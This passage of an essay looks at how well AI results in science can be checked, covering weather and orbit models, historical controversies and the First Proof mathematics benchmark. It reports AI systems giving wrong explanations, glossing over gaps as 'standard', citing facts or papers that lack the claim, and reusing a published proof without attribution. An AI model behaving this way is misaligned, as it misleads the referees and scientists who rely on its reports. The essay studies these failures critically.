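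The hard categories also help show where people can trust these models. Programs like AlphaFold rely heavily on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, and CASP lists proteins with little evolutionary information, such as some from viruses, among the remaining weaknesses. Knowing these limits matters because the AlphaFold database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to King, while CASP obtained only 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds.

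Each of the 200 million predictions comes with estimates of how accurate its parts are. CASP also tests these estimates, and has found the ones that developers supply with their own models consistently reliable. A biologist can therefore often see which parts of a structure to doubt without knowing how the program produced it.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters get a new blind test every day because nobody can train a model on tomorrow's weather. They also test machine-learned models on past years before using them.

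In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their model, GraphCast, on weather from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018. They held out a whole year because weather changes little between 6 a.m. and noon. If they had held out random hours, the training data would have included weather nearly identical to the test data. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

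The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced a model based on GraphCast. NOAA found that this model predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than the agency's physics-based model at longer range, but predicted their strength less accurately.

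Scientists use several measures partly because a single average can favour unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with each equally likely, and none on the other. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time. Otherwise, the forecast is wrong by 20 mm in both towns, and the squared errors add up to 20² + 20² = 800, so the average over many storms is 400. A forecaster who always predicts 10 mm in both towns scores 10² + 10² = 200 every time, which is better because lower scores mean less error, but the predicted weather never happens. Networks trained to minimise squared error tend to produce blurred forecasts for this reason, so meteorologists also check whether the forecasts contain a realistic amount of detail.

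A model with a good average score can also fail in rare conditions. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained a network called FourCastNet after removing all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from its training data. It forecast the world's weather about as well as before, but it could not forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean, the network could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

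### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model may fail under new conditions because it has learned a rule that agrees with the real one only where people tested it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on a planet, and applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

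They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On held-out solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further, to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that its answers implied. The correct law is

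F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

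Networks trained on the board game Othello gave a clue to what was going wrong. Vafa and colleagues took one that had been trained only to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. It often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. It seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict moves.

Such networks may still be able to learn Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to Vafa and colleagues' decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

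With 100 past positions, the network's internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, they encoded the force. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network given only the last two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force.

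The network that had learned ellipses made the better predictions, because fitting a curve through many points averages out errors. Anyone choosing between the two networks by test score would therefore have picked Kepler's rule over Newton's. More orbits of the same kind could not have separated the two rules, because the planets in both teams' simulations did not pull on one another and so moved in ellipses. A test with two heavy planets passing close together could have separated them, because the planets would have pulled each other off their elliptical paths.

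Liu and colleagues found the force inside the network because they knew what to look for, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Finding it there also does not prove that the network uses it to make predictions. Scientists studying something new have no known law to compare a model with, so Jeannot worries that they couldn't tell when a machine-generated theory stops working.

### A correct answer with the wrong explanation

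When an AI system explains its own result, people can use the explanation to work out where the result should hold. But the explanation can be wrong even when the result is right. Eulig (2026) studied this in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using 28 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a known problem in particle physics.

The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. A fast charged particle gives off a faint light as it passes through ice, and the agents had to use the arrival times of this light to work out whether the particle was an electron or a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so the detector gets a sharp first burst from the short part of the track whose light points at it. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds.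 One good way to tell them apart is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

In five runs, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 got no hint about what to measure, and it did not settle on this quantity in any of them. In three of the five, it calculated something similar: the share of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range. This separated the particles well when they passed 10 metres from the detector, with an average of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agent's explanation was that the electron's compact shower produced a sharper first burst. Its own data contradicted this:

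| Share of photons arriving | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 20–25% of the event's time range | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| In the first 20–25% of the event's time range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Within 1 nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Within 1 nanosecond of the first photon | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The muons had the sharper first burst. The agent's quantity worked at 10 metres because it was in effect a count of photons. The detector picked up about eight times as many photons from an electron as from a muon, and with more photons there is more chance that one will arrive very late. If 100 photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one more arrives after 80, the time range is 80 nanoseconds, and its first quarter contains every photon except the last. At 25 metres both particles produced only about four photons, and the difference disappeared.

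This quantity would have passed a held-out test at 10 metres, because it did separate the particles there. The agent had also found that the separation faded with distance, and had limited its claims accordingly. Eulig showed that the explanation was false by calculating the one-nanosecond share from the same data. That check is possible only if someone already knows a good quantity to compare with.

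In four other runs, the agents made mistakes that are easier to catch, because they claimed that a rule held generally. Eulig proposes a check for such claims that takes little effort. A person uses the agent's explanation to predict whether a measurement should rise or fall under slightly different conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then looks at the data for those conditions. If the prediction fails, someone reviews the claim before anyone accepts it.

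In one of these runs, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that arrival times would be more spread out for electrons than for muons at every distance. Electrons did have the larger spread at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds, against 4.73 for muons), but muons had the larger spread at 20 metres (10.25 nanoseconds, against 9.10 for electrons) and at 25 metres. Checking this would have needed at most one more simulation, and in all four runs the agents already had the data.

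The two checks together caught all seven cases of a correct answer with a wrong explanation, but Eulig designed them after identifying those cases, so this does not show how well they would work on new ones. All 28 runs used the same simulator, and one person judged them. Newer models may also make such mistakes more or less often. A wrong explanation can still pass the check if it makes correct predictions in every regime anyone tries. However, the check requires neither access to the model's internals nor a known answer, so scientists could use it on a new discovery.

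### Whether opacity is the problem

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models limits what people can learn from it more than the model's opacity does. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

Simple models can also fail to explain what they model. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, counters of two colours move whenever too few of their neighbours are the same colour. The colours end up separated even if the rule would let every counter stay in a mixed neighbourhood. The model is easy to understand, but it does not explain segregation in a real city without evidence that people there move for similar reasons. A neural network that recognises skin cancer is opaque, but doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with whether it is cancerous.

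Before trusting a network to forecast a hurricane stronger than any on record, someone who followed Sullivan would ask for evidence that the patterns it relies on also drive storms that strong, because a high score on past storms would not be enough to show this.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that people who do not understand a network are limited in what they can understand with it. For example, one group of developers noticed that their skin cancer network was more likely to call a mole cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, probably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer does not support a network that relies on the ruler. Similarly, physicists have excellent evidence that gravity governs orbits, but that evidence did not make the force laws in Vafa and colleagues'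 network any better. So Sullivan is right to ask for evidence of a link, but people often need to know something about what the model uses before they can collect that evidence.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that a model's opacity matters much less when scientists use the model to find ideas than when they use its output as evidence for a claim.

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network with more than 13,000 adjustable numbers to predict where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes. It scored 0.849 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, while a standard calculation of stress scored 0.583. The team found that a few simpler measures of stress, which seismologists had seldom used for this purpose, closely matched the network's predictions. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable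 numbers did as well as the network. Seismologists can test such a formula on new earthquakes without trusting the network that led to it. But a city that used the network's map to decide where to put emergency shelters would need evidence that the network was reliable.

On Duede's view, meteorologists could use an opaque network's forecast to decide where to send a research aircraft without testing the network much first, since the aircraft's measurements would provide the evidence. To justify an evacuation, they would need the kind of support that computational reliabilists ask for, including a track record in comparable storms.

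Opacity can still do harm when a model only suggests ideas. Scientists will notice if a suggestion fails its test, but not if the model steers them away from a better one. Eulig similarly argues that wrong explanations can lead people to overlook an unexpected signal.

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) helps make requests for transparency more precise by distinguishing three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing what overall procedure a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how its code carries out that procedure, and run transparency is knowing what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. Each calls for a different kind of investigation. If a hurricane forecast failed, engineers could inspect the code for bugs, use records of the run to check whether a faulty satellite reading was to blame, and repeat the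 run on another computer.

Neither step would reveal the procedure the network had learned, because that procedure is stored in its weights. Researchers can, however, change the input and see whether the output responds as physics predicts. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with the network Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024). In one experiment, they added a steady source of heat to the tropical atmosphere, and the network produced realistic patterns of wind and pressure, although its training data contained nothing quite like these artificial conditions. This is better evidence that the network has learned some real physics than another year of good scores would be. The network is still not intelligible in de Regt's sense, since meteorologists have to run it to find out what it will predict.

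## Whether conceptual fit has been a good guide to truth

The Bayesian argument for doubting results that fit badly with existing concepts depends on how often such results turn out to be true, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. In some well-documented cases from the history of science, scientists made a serious mistake by doubting a result for this reason, while in others they were right to doubt it.

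### Correct results that met resistance

Kuhn's main example is Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687. Gottfried Leibniz and other critics demanded a mechanical cause for gravity, but the theory won acceptance, in large part because its predictions succeeded. It implied that the earth is slightly flattened at the poles, while French surveys had suggested that it is elongated. An expedition to Lapland in 1736–37 confirmed the flattening. In 1759 Halley's comet passed the sun about a month from the date Alexis Clairaut had calculated.

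In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart, citing matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists objected that nothing could push a continent through the solid ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that Wegener's proposed forces were far too weak. Wegener was right that the continents had drifted, although his critics were right about the forces. They also had reason to distrust his figures, because he thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real speed is a few centimetres at most.

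The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor, which has stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the earth's magnetic field and spreads outwards. If so, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. By 1966 surveys had found this pattern at some ridges, and within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

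Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the lack of a mechanism cannot fully explain why geologists took so long to accept the theory. Arthur Holmes had proposed a mechanism by the end of the 1920s, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but it persuaded few people. In the 1960s, geologists accepted that continents move while still disagreeing about what drives them.

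In 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an ordered solid that seemed mathematically impossible. When he fired electrons at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, they made a pattern of sharp spots, a sign that the atoms were ordered. But the pattern had fivefold symmetry, meaning it looked the same after a fifth of a turn. Crystallographers believed that the atoms in an ordered solid repeat at regular intervals, and no pattern that repeats this way can have fivefold symmetry.

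To see why, suppose one could, and take two equivalent points that are as close together as any in the pattern, a distance d apart. Rotate each around the other by 72° so that both swing to the same side. The symmetry requires equivalent points at the two new positions, but these are only

d − 2d cos 72° ≈ 0.38d

apart, which is closer than the closest pair.

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, argued that Shechtman had mistaken several ordinary crystals growing together for a single new one. Shechtman and three colleagues did not publish their results until November 1984. The proof above is correct, but the assumption that order requires repetition was false. Roger Penrose had already described orderly tilings that never repeat, and within weeks of the publication Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt showed that atoms arranged in a similar way would produce Shechtman's spots. By 1987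 other laboratories had grown pieces large enough for X-ray measurements, which persuaded most crystallographers. Their international union later changed its definition of a crystal, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2011.

### Claims that deserved doubt

On 23 September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to have exceeded the speed of light on the 730 km trip from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, they travelled about 20 parts per million faster than light. CERN warned at once that a change to Einstein's theory was an unlikely explanation, because many earlier searches had found no departures from it.

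A supernova seen in 1987 made OPERA's claim that neutrinos travelled faster than light by 20 parts per million look especially doubtful. The supernova's neutrinos had travelled for about 168,000 years, so at that speed they would have arrived more than three years before its light. They arrived within hours of it. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), the OPERA team's corrected paper, gives the supernova's limit on the relative difference between the speeds of neutrinos and light as two parts per billion. This did not strictly refute OPERA's claim, because the supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and the effect might have grown with energy.

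In November OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got the same result, but the new test relied on the same faulty timing system. A badly connected optical cable had delayed the clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds. The neutrinos had seemed only about 60 nanoseconds early because a clock that ran slightly fast hid part of the error. Adam and colleagues dated the fault using cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. In March 2012 another experiment, ICARUS, which had its own timing, reported seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. By June four experiments, including OPERA, agreed that neutrinos travelled at that speed.

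The claim about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a less extreme case because it did not contradict any basic law. In July 2023 a team in Seoul claimed that LK-99 was a superconductor, a material without electrical resistance, at normal pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. In *A spectacular superconductor claim is making news. Here's why experts are doubtful*, Cho (2023) reported the physicist Michael Norman's objection that lead and copper atoms have similar electronic structures, so replacing some of the lead with copper should make little difference. Other objections did not depend on theory. Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* listed earlier room-temperature claims that had failed, and noted that the team had published the same data twice on scales that differed by a factor of about 7,000.

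Researchers took less than a month to answer whether LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor. Dan Garisto reported in *Nature* that the chemist Prashant Jain recognised 104.8 °C, the temperature at which the samples' resistance fell, because copper sulphide, an impurity in them, changes structure at about that temperature. A Beijing team then compared a sample containing 5% copper sulphide with one containing 70%, and only the second showed the sudden drop in resistance. On 14 August a team in Stuttgart reported that it had made pure LK-99, whose crystals were purple, transparent and an excellent insulator. Three years later, superconductors still needed extreme cold or extreme pressure, according to *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026).

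In these cases, the lack of an explanation was a worse reason to doubt a result than a conflict with a well-tested theory. It misled Newton's and Wegener's critics, and it would have kept lithium from patients. Physicists who doubted the reported faster-than-light neutrinos because they conflicted with relativity were right. Shechtman's critics also relied on a well-tested rule, but they applied it to a kind of solid that nobody had examined.

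Doubt also did little damage where people could test the claim quickly. Physicists who disbelieved OPERA's result could check it with another detector in the same laboratory. But geologists could not survey the magnetism of the ocean floor in detail until after the Second World War, and many who disbelieved Wegener stopped looking for evidence.

### How easily people explain things that are not so

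OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said in September 2011 that it was too early to attempt interpretations, but theorists attempted them anyway. *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) cites one paper on the subject whose first version was submitted three days after the announcement. Some of the ideas predated the result. Vissani, Mitra and Pagliaroli (2012), in *A Critical Appraisal of Some Concepts Used in Neutrino Physics*, recall that earlier theories had allowed neutrino speeds to differ from the speed of light by one part in 10,000, about five times the difference OPERA reported.

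Explanations of LK-99 came almost as fast. Within about two weeks, Griffin (2023), in *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite*, had calculated that its electrons should have "flat bands", meaning that their energy hardly depends on how they move. Known high-temperature superconductors often have this feature. Several other groups found the same, according to *Current percolation model for the special resistivity behavior observed in Cu-doped Apatite* (2023), and some proposed that the flat bands explained the reported superconductivity.

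But flat bands could support arguments both for and against superconductivity in LK-99. *Pb-apatite framework as a generator of novel flat-band CuO based physics* (2023) offers them as the cause of the superconductivity if it is real, and as a guide to finding other materials if it is not. *Pb9Cu(PO4)6(OH)2* (2023) argues that flat bands work against superconductivity when the electrons are stuck to individual atoms. Later measurements of the crystal's structure indicated that the electrons in LK-99 are stuck in this way.

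A still clearer example comes from particle physics. In December 2015, two experiments at CERN saw hints of a new particle about 800 times as heavy as a proton. According to *Lost in Math?* (2019), ten papers about it appeared within a day and 500 within eight months. The signal then disappeared when more data were collected. In *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, Fowlie (2021) complains that this happens regularly.

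An explanation is good evidence for a claim only if people would have struggled to find one had the claim been false. If theorists can explain 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones, finding an explanation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.1. An AI system that writes fluent explanations on request could raise the share of false claims that can be explained. Vine and Matthews's explanation of magnetic stripes on the seafloor deserved more weight because it implied that the stripes would be symmetric about mid-ocean ridges, and surveys could have failed to find that symmetry.

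### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

These cases can't show how often poor fit misleads scientists. It did so in three out of five of them, but they were chosen because they are famous, and they are famous partly because of how they turned out. Suppose scientists meet 1,000 claims that fit badly, and 20 are true. If historians write about all 20 but only the 20 most entertaining failures, their readers will think that half of such claims are true, when the real figure is 2%.

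The record also omits true claims that scientists dismissed and nobody revived, which would make poor fit look like a more reliable sign of falsehood than it is. To know whether fit helps at all, one would also need the corresponding figure for claims that fit well, including false ones that people accepted with little checking.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many unremarkable results there were for each striking one. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) puts the probability that chance would produce a signal as strong as the 2015 hint of a new particle at about five in a million. But if physicists had about 10,000 opportunities to see something equally striking, the probability that chance would produce at least one such signal is about 5%, which makes the signal much weaker evidence than the first figure suggests.

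### What scientists think of machine-generated ideas

A more systematic approach is to ask many scientists to judge many ideas. The largest study of this kind, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle and background but left out the authors' hypotheses. One puzzle was why borrowers repay more reliably when a group shares responsibility for a loan. Then 26 models proposed answers, and each author received five that differed clearly from one another.

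The 6,749 scientists who took part rated each idea they were given from 1 to 9 on how novel it was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. They returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Researchers in a study by Bao and colleagues favoured ideas that resembled their own. The study measured resemblance with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. When one idea scored 0.1 higher than another for similarity to a researcher's own hypothesis, the researcher rated it about 0.34 points higher for likelihood of being true and 0.32 points lower for novelty. The researcher's willingness to adopt it was also 0.13 points higher than the ratings for likely truth, novelty and feasibility would predict.

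This could be a prejudice in favour of the familiar, but it could also be reasonable. The scientists had already written papers about their hypotheses, and if their data had supported a hypothesis, similar ideas were more likely to be true. The extra willingness to adopt similar ideas is harder to justify this way, though it may partly reflect what a scientist has the skills and equipment to pursue.

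Nobody tested the ideas, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations. The ratings came from only 5,259 of the participants, less than 5% of the 112,101 scientists invited, although those who replied resembled the rest in age, field and publication record. The models, such as GPT-4o and o3, were much weaker than those of late 2026. The ideas were ordinary hypotheses in familiar terms, so the ratings are weak evidence of how scientists would judge a result they lacked the concepts to explain.

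### Novelty in grant review and publication

Research on human proposals suggests a similar reluctance. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a medical school's grant competition. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores.

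Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. This seems to conflict with the 2026 study, but researchers who work on the same subject can disagree. A specialist may notice more flaws in proposals on their subject and still prefer hypotheses that resemble their own.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and counted pairs from more distant fields as more novel. About 11% of the papers were novel. Highly novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and were slow to attract citations. But over 15 years they were more likely than other papers to be among the most cited 1% in their field, although their citation counts also varied more.

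These findings suggest, but do not prove, that journals and early readers undervalue some novel work. The study covers only published papers. If editors demand more of novel papers, the ones they accept will be unusually good, and the later success of those papers would not mean that the rejected ones were as good. The study also relies on citations, which measure how much other researchers use a paper, and researchers can cite a false claim for years.

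### Telling a bias from good judgement

Low scores for novel proposals may be accurate rather than biased, since novel ideas may fail more often. Comparing novel and familiar proposals that got the same score shows which is the case. Suppose 30% of familiar proposals with a score of 6 out of 10 succeed. If 30% of novel proposals with that score also succeed, reviewers have allowed for novelty correctly, even if novel proposals score much lower on average. If 45% succeed, reviewers have scored novel proposals too low.

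Two things make this comparison difficult. First, funders usually support only high-scoring proposals, so nobody learns what the others would have achieved. A funder could solve this by choosing some projects by lottery, regardless of score. Second, some successes are more valuable than others. A funder might reasonably prefer a 10% chance of a new class of antibiotics to a 40% chance of a slightly better dose of an old antibiotic, so researchers would have to record the value of each success as well as how often projects succeeded.

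The comparison should be easier for machine-generated ideas, because a laboratory can keep everything its AI system proposes, whereas historians cannot recover every odd claim that scientists ignored in 1912. The ideas from the 2026 study already have ratings. Laboratories could test a few hundred of them, chosen at random from each level of the scale, to see whether the ideas least like the authors' own were true more often than the authors expected.

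## Whether evaluation can keep pace with discovery

A laboratory can test a few hundred machine-generated ideas to learn how well scientists judge them, but it could not test everything AI systems now produce. In some fields, results already arrive faster than people can check them.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Specialists will drop other work to check a solution to a famous problem, so checking is least likely to be delayed for these 32 results.

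Ordinary papers get less attention, and there are many more of them. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. In its October announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. Its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

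Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. The limit restricts how many papers each person can send, so new submitters can offset it. If someone who used to submit ten papers a month now submits two, four new people submitting two each make up the difference. The limit also applies equally to careful and careless work. The monthly totals cover every subject on the server and include papers written without AI, so they are a better measure of moderators' workload than of machine output.

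Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems that the model attempted. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen.

### How a backlog grows

If a field receives 1,000 claims a month and its experts can check 600, the backlog grows by 400 a month. After a year it contains 4,800 claims, which would take the experts eight months to check even if no new claims arrived.

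Now suppose half of the claims are false, and the field starts using an automatic filter that removes 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Of each month's 1,000 claims, it removes 400 false ones and 25 true ones, leaving 575 for experts to check. The backlog stops growing, but experts have time for only 25 claims from it each month, so they would need 16 years to clear the 4,800 that have built up.

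If submissions then double, 1,150 claims pass the filter each month and the backlog grows by 550 a month, faster than before the field had a filter. Even a filter that removed every false claim would leave 950 true ones, and the backlog would still grow by 350 a month.

A filter's value also depends on how many of the incoming claims are true. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of claims that experts must read for each true one that reaches them:

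1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of claims that are true, r is the share of false claims that the filter removes, and f is the share of true claims that it removes. If half the claims are true, the filter above reduces the number of claims experts read for each true one they find from 2 to about 1.2. If only 5% are true, the number falls from 20 to 5, a much larger reduction, although four of every five claims that experts read are still false.

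In this arithmetic, every claim takes the same time to check. But a series of experiments called First Proof found in 2026 that real proofs vary a great deal in how long they take to check.

### How First Proof chose its problems

A group of mathematicians started First Proof to test how well AI systems solve research problems without help. They used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but had not yet published, so that the systems could not look up the answers.

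*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten questions in February. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The organisers encrypted the answers and published them about a week later. Anyone could take part in any way they liked, and there was no formal grading scheme. Different proofs of the same statement can all be correct, so the organisers thought only experts could grade them.

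Liu reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct. This is weak evidence of what the model could do alone, because people helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by human judgement. Choosing the best attempt is also evaluation, and a count of correct answers doesn't include that work.

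The organisers controlled the second batch much more tightly. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked contributors for problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Each contributor also stated in writing beforehand what was new in the argument and how hard the problem was. The organisers tried the candidate problems on public AI models and dropped two, because the models' answers showed the results followed quickly from published work. A specialist then refereed each human solution.

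The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each up to 24 hours and no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because server errors stopped one system from answering one problem. Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to grade them. Each solution was labelled with a random animal name so that referees would not know which system had written it. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection.

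Some referees were unsure how to tell a minor error from a major one. The organisers told them to consider an error minor if they would trust a mathematician who knew the subject to fix it, without needing to see the correction. The grades therefore also indicate how much checking remains, since only proofs that need major revisions have to be refereed again.

### The cost of reading wrong proofs

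In the second batch, referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions with one of the top two grades, asked for major revisions to three, and rejected 19. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six. The server errors had kept it from answering another, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives its score as "six or seven".

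ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117, or less than $12 each. If the 30 referees worked for both days of their meeting, they spent about a day and a half of specialist time on each solution, which costs far more than $12. At that rate, reading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 specialist-days, even if none were longer than First Proof's limit of 12 pages.

Referees can reject some wrong proofs in moments. One proposed solution to a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes began with two inequalities. A referee noticed that multiplying every length by a number c multiplied the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. Such inequalities cannot hold for boxes of every size, so the proof was wrong from its first page.

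Other mistakes were much harder to spot. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a supposedly complete proof for a problem about equations with random noise. At the key step, it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be exceptions in a set with probability zero. Those exceptions were what made the problem difficult. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

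For another problem, ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" that it said was in the literature, but the referees found that it was not. They thought it was probably true, and they went beyond checking the work and spent a lot of time looking for the missing proof themselves before they and the editors decided on rejection.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain it. A referee might therefore read several correct pages before reaching the gap. Correct proofs could also be slow to read. One referee found no mathematical fault in a solution about lattices, but thought its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that it was hard to check line by line.

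Referees also had to find out whether a correct proof was new. Three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar theorem. Two of them never cited his paper, although one had copied its labels and terminology. Jiang, Liang and colleagues note in their survey of formal mathematics, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), that a correct proof may still contribute nothing new. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), current mathematical AI systems verify correctness but not novelty.

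AI could help referees check whether someone has already proved a theorem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had actually found solutions in published papers, including some unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", but the model had done the kind of search that referees need.

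### Paying systems to stay silent

The third batch, in October, had different rules. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) states that the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long and that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer, and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

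If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability q has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so it gains by answering only if q is more than one half. This rule saves referees' time if systems can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

| System | Correct answers out of 10 | Problems it declined |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 |
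| MerLean | 4 | 0 |
| Siege | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | 0 |

Humanize, which uses Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, answered every problem, but referees found major errors in all ten answers. Siege, which Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5, gave referees only two wrong proofs to read, while MerLean gave them six. Ranking the systems by correct answers alone puts Siege below MerLean, but a field with a backlog might prefer Siege because it wastes less of the referees' time.

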